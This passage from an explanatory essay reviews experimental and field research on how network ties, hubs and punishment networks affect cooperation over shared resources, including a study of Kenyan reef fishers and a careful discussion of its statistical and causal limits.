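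Who occupies the hubs may matter more than whether hubs exist. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The researchers first identified the responders who cared most about fairness. When they put these people in the best-connected positions, offers to them and others became fairer. Aragón's students, by contrast, received their positions at random. The ultimatum game differs from a commons because a responder can punish an unfair offer directly, so the finding applies most naturally to hubs who can punish others.

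### Punishment along a network

Many users of real commons can see and punish only some of the others, but Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2012) note in *Network architecture, cooperation and punishment in public good experiments* that nearly all experiments on punishment let everyone monitor and punish everyone else. Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori (2020), in *Monitoring and punishment networks in an experimental common pool resource dilemma*, compared three networks in a game in which players extracted from a shared resource. In the first, everyone could observe and punish everyone else. In the second, the players formed a circle and could observe and punish the two people beside them. In the third, each could observe and punish only one of these neighbours.

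Players punished free-riders in all three versions, most severely in the circle where neighbors could punish each other. But both circles were more efficient than the complete network, where players could punish more people and so punished more overall. More ties made enforcement more expensive, and the ostracism model omits this cost.

Removing ties can also make sanctions less effective at raising contributions. In a public goods experiment from 2015, Andreas Leibbrandt and colleagues let everyone see what everyone else contributed but restricted who could punish whom. Contributions fell whenever any tie was missing from the punishment network. The two studies differ in the game and in whether the missing ties also limited what people knew. They also judge success differently, and contributions can be higher even when players earn less after paying for punishment.

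An experiment by Abatayo and Lynham (2023), in *Data on how abundance of resource inflows and punishment types*, used a resource closer to the reservoir in the ostracism model. Students in groups of ten chose high or low effort to extract from a resource that changed from round to round. The researchers varied whether the inflow was high or low, and whether participants could impose financial or social punishment. They did not vary who could punish whom, so the experiment tests parts of the model but not its predictions about average degree.

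### Density and central people in real commons

Experiments assign people to network positions, whereas resource users choose their own contacts. In a 2009 review of social networks in natural resource governance, Örjan Bodin and Beatrice Crona argued that more ties help people develop trust and act together, but only up to a point. In a very dense network, people may come to know and believe the same things, which leaves them less able to adapt. Central people can help start collective action by mobilising others, but a network that depends on a few of them is less suited to solving complex problems over the long term. No network feature was beneficial at every level, and strengthening one could weaken another.

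Field studies can also compare networks with the state of the resource. For *Social-ecological alignment and ecological conditions in coral reefs* (2019), Barnes, Bodin and colleagues interviewed 648 fishers in five communities along about 100 kilometres of the Kenyan coast. They asked the fishers who they exchanged information and advice with about fishing and its management. They worked out who was competing for the same fish from each fisher's main gear and records of what that type of gear catches. Divers then surveyed the reefs.

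In three of the five communities, but not the other two, fishers who competed for the same species were more likely to have ties with each other than chance would predict. These three communities had a greater weight of fish per hectare on average, and their fish performed a wider range of ecological roles. Only these three communities had agreed on restrictions on fishing gear.

The total number of ties does not seem to explain the difference. Fishers had between 1.5 and 3.5 contacts on average, and the underlying tendency to form ties was similar in all five places. Hubs don't explain it either. Fishers everywhere were more likely to have ties to community leaders, but beyond that, ties did not consistently concentrate on a few people. The three communities stood out because their ties connected people who affected each other's catch.

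This finding is consistent with models in which ties let people respond to each other's harvests, but it does not show that fishers copy successful neighbours or ostracise those who overfish. Barnes and colleagues propose instead that competitors who talk to each other build trust and agree on rules. They note that face-to-face communication is among the most reliable ways to raise cooperation in experiments. The network games that tested hubs and average degree largely excluded such communication, because players were anonymous and could react only to each other's choices. Ties may therefore matter more in a fishing community than the results from Aragón suggest.

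### What a comparison of five communities can show

Barnes and colleagues compared the two groups of communities on sea temperature, coral cover, fishing pressure and other conditions that could affect fish, and found no significant differences. This makes some alternative explanations less likely. But with only three communities in one group and two in the other, the comparison could miss even large differences in fishing pressure.

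The evidence on the reefs is also less certain than one might expect from the number of interviews. The difference in the weight of fish is significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the better-connected communities could not have had fewer fish. The difference in ecological roles is clearer. Both comparisons use several surveys per community, but networks vary only between communities. Even if the networks had no connection with the reefs, the three communities with ties between competitors would have the three best reefs by chance one time in ten.

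The comparison also doesn't establish the direction of cause and effect. Ties between competitors may have led to better rules and more fish. But a healthier reef may also make it easier for competitors to get along, and conflict over gear may prevent both ties and rules. Earlier research reported such conflict in the two communities without gear restrictions. Barnes and colleagues also chose the communities partly because their success in managing reefs varied, so the sample is not representative of the coast.

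Surveying the same communities repeatedly could show whether ties between competitors form before or after the reefs improve. A stronger test would be to help fishers in some randomly chosen communities make contact with their competitors, then compare catches and reefs with those in the remaining communities.
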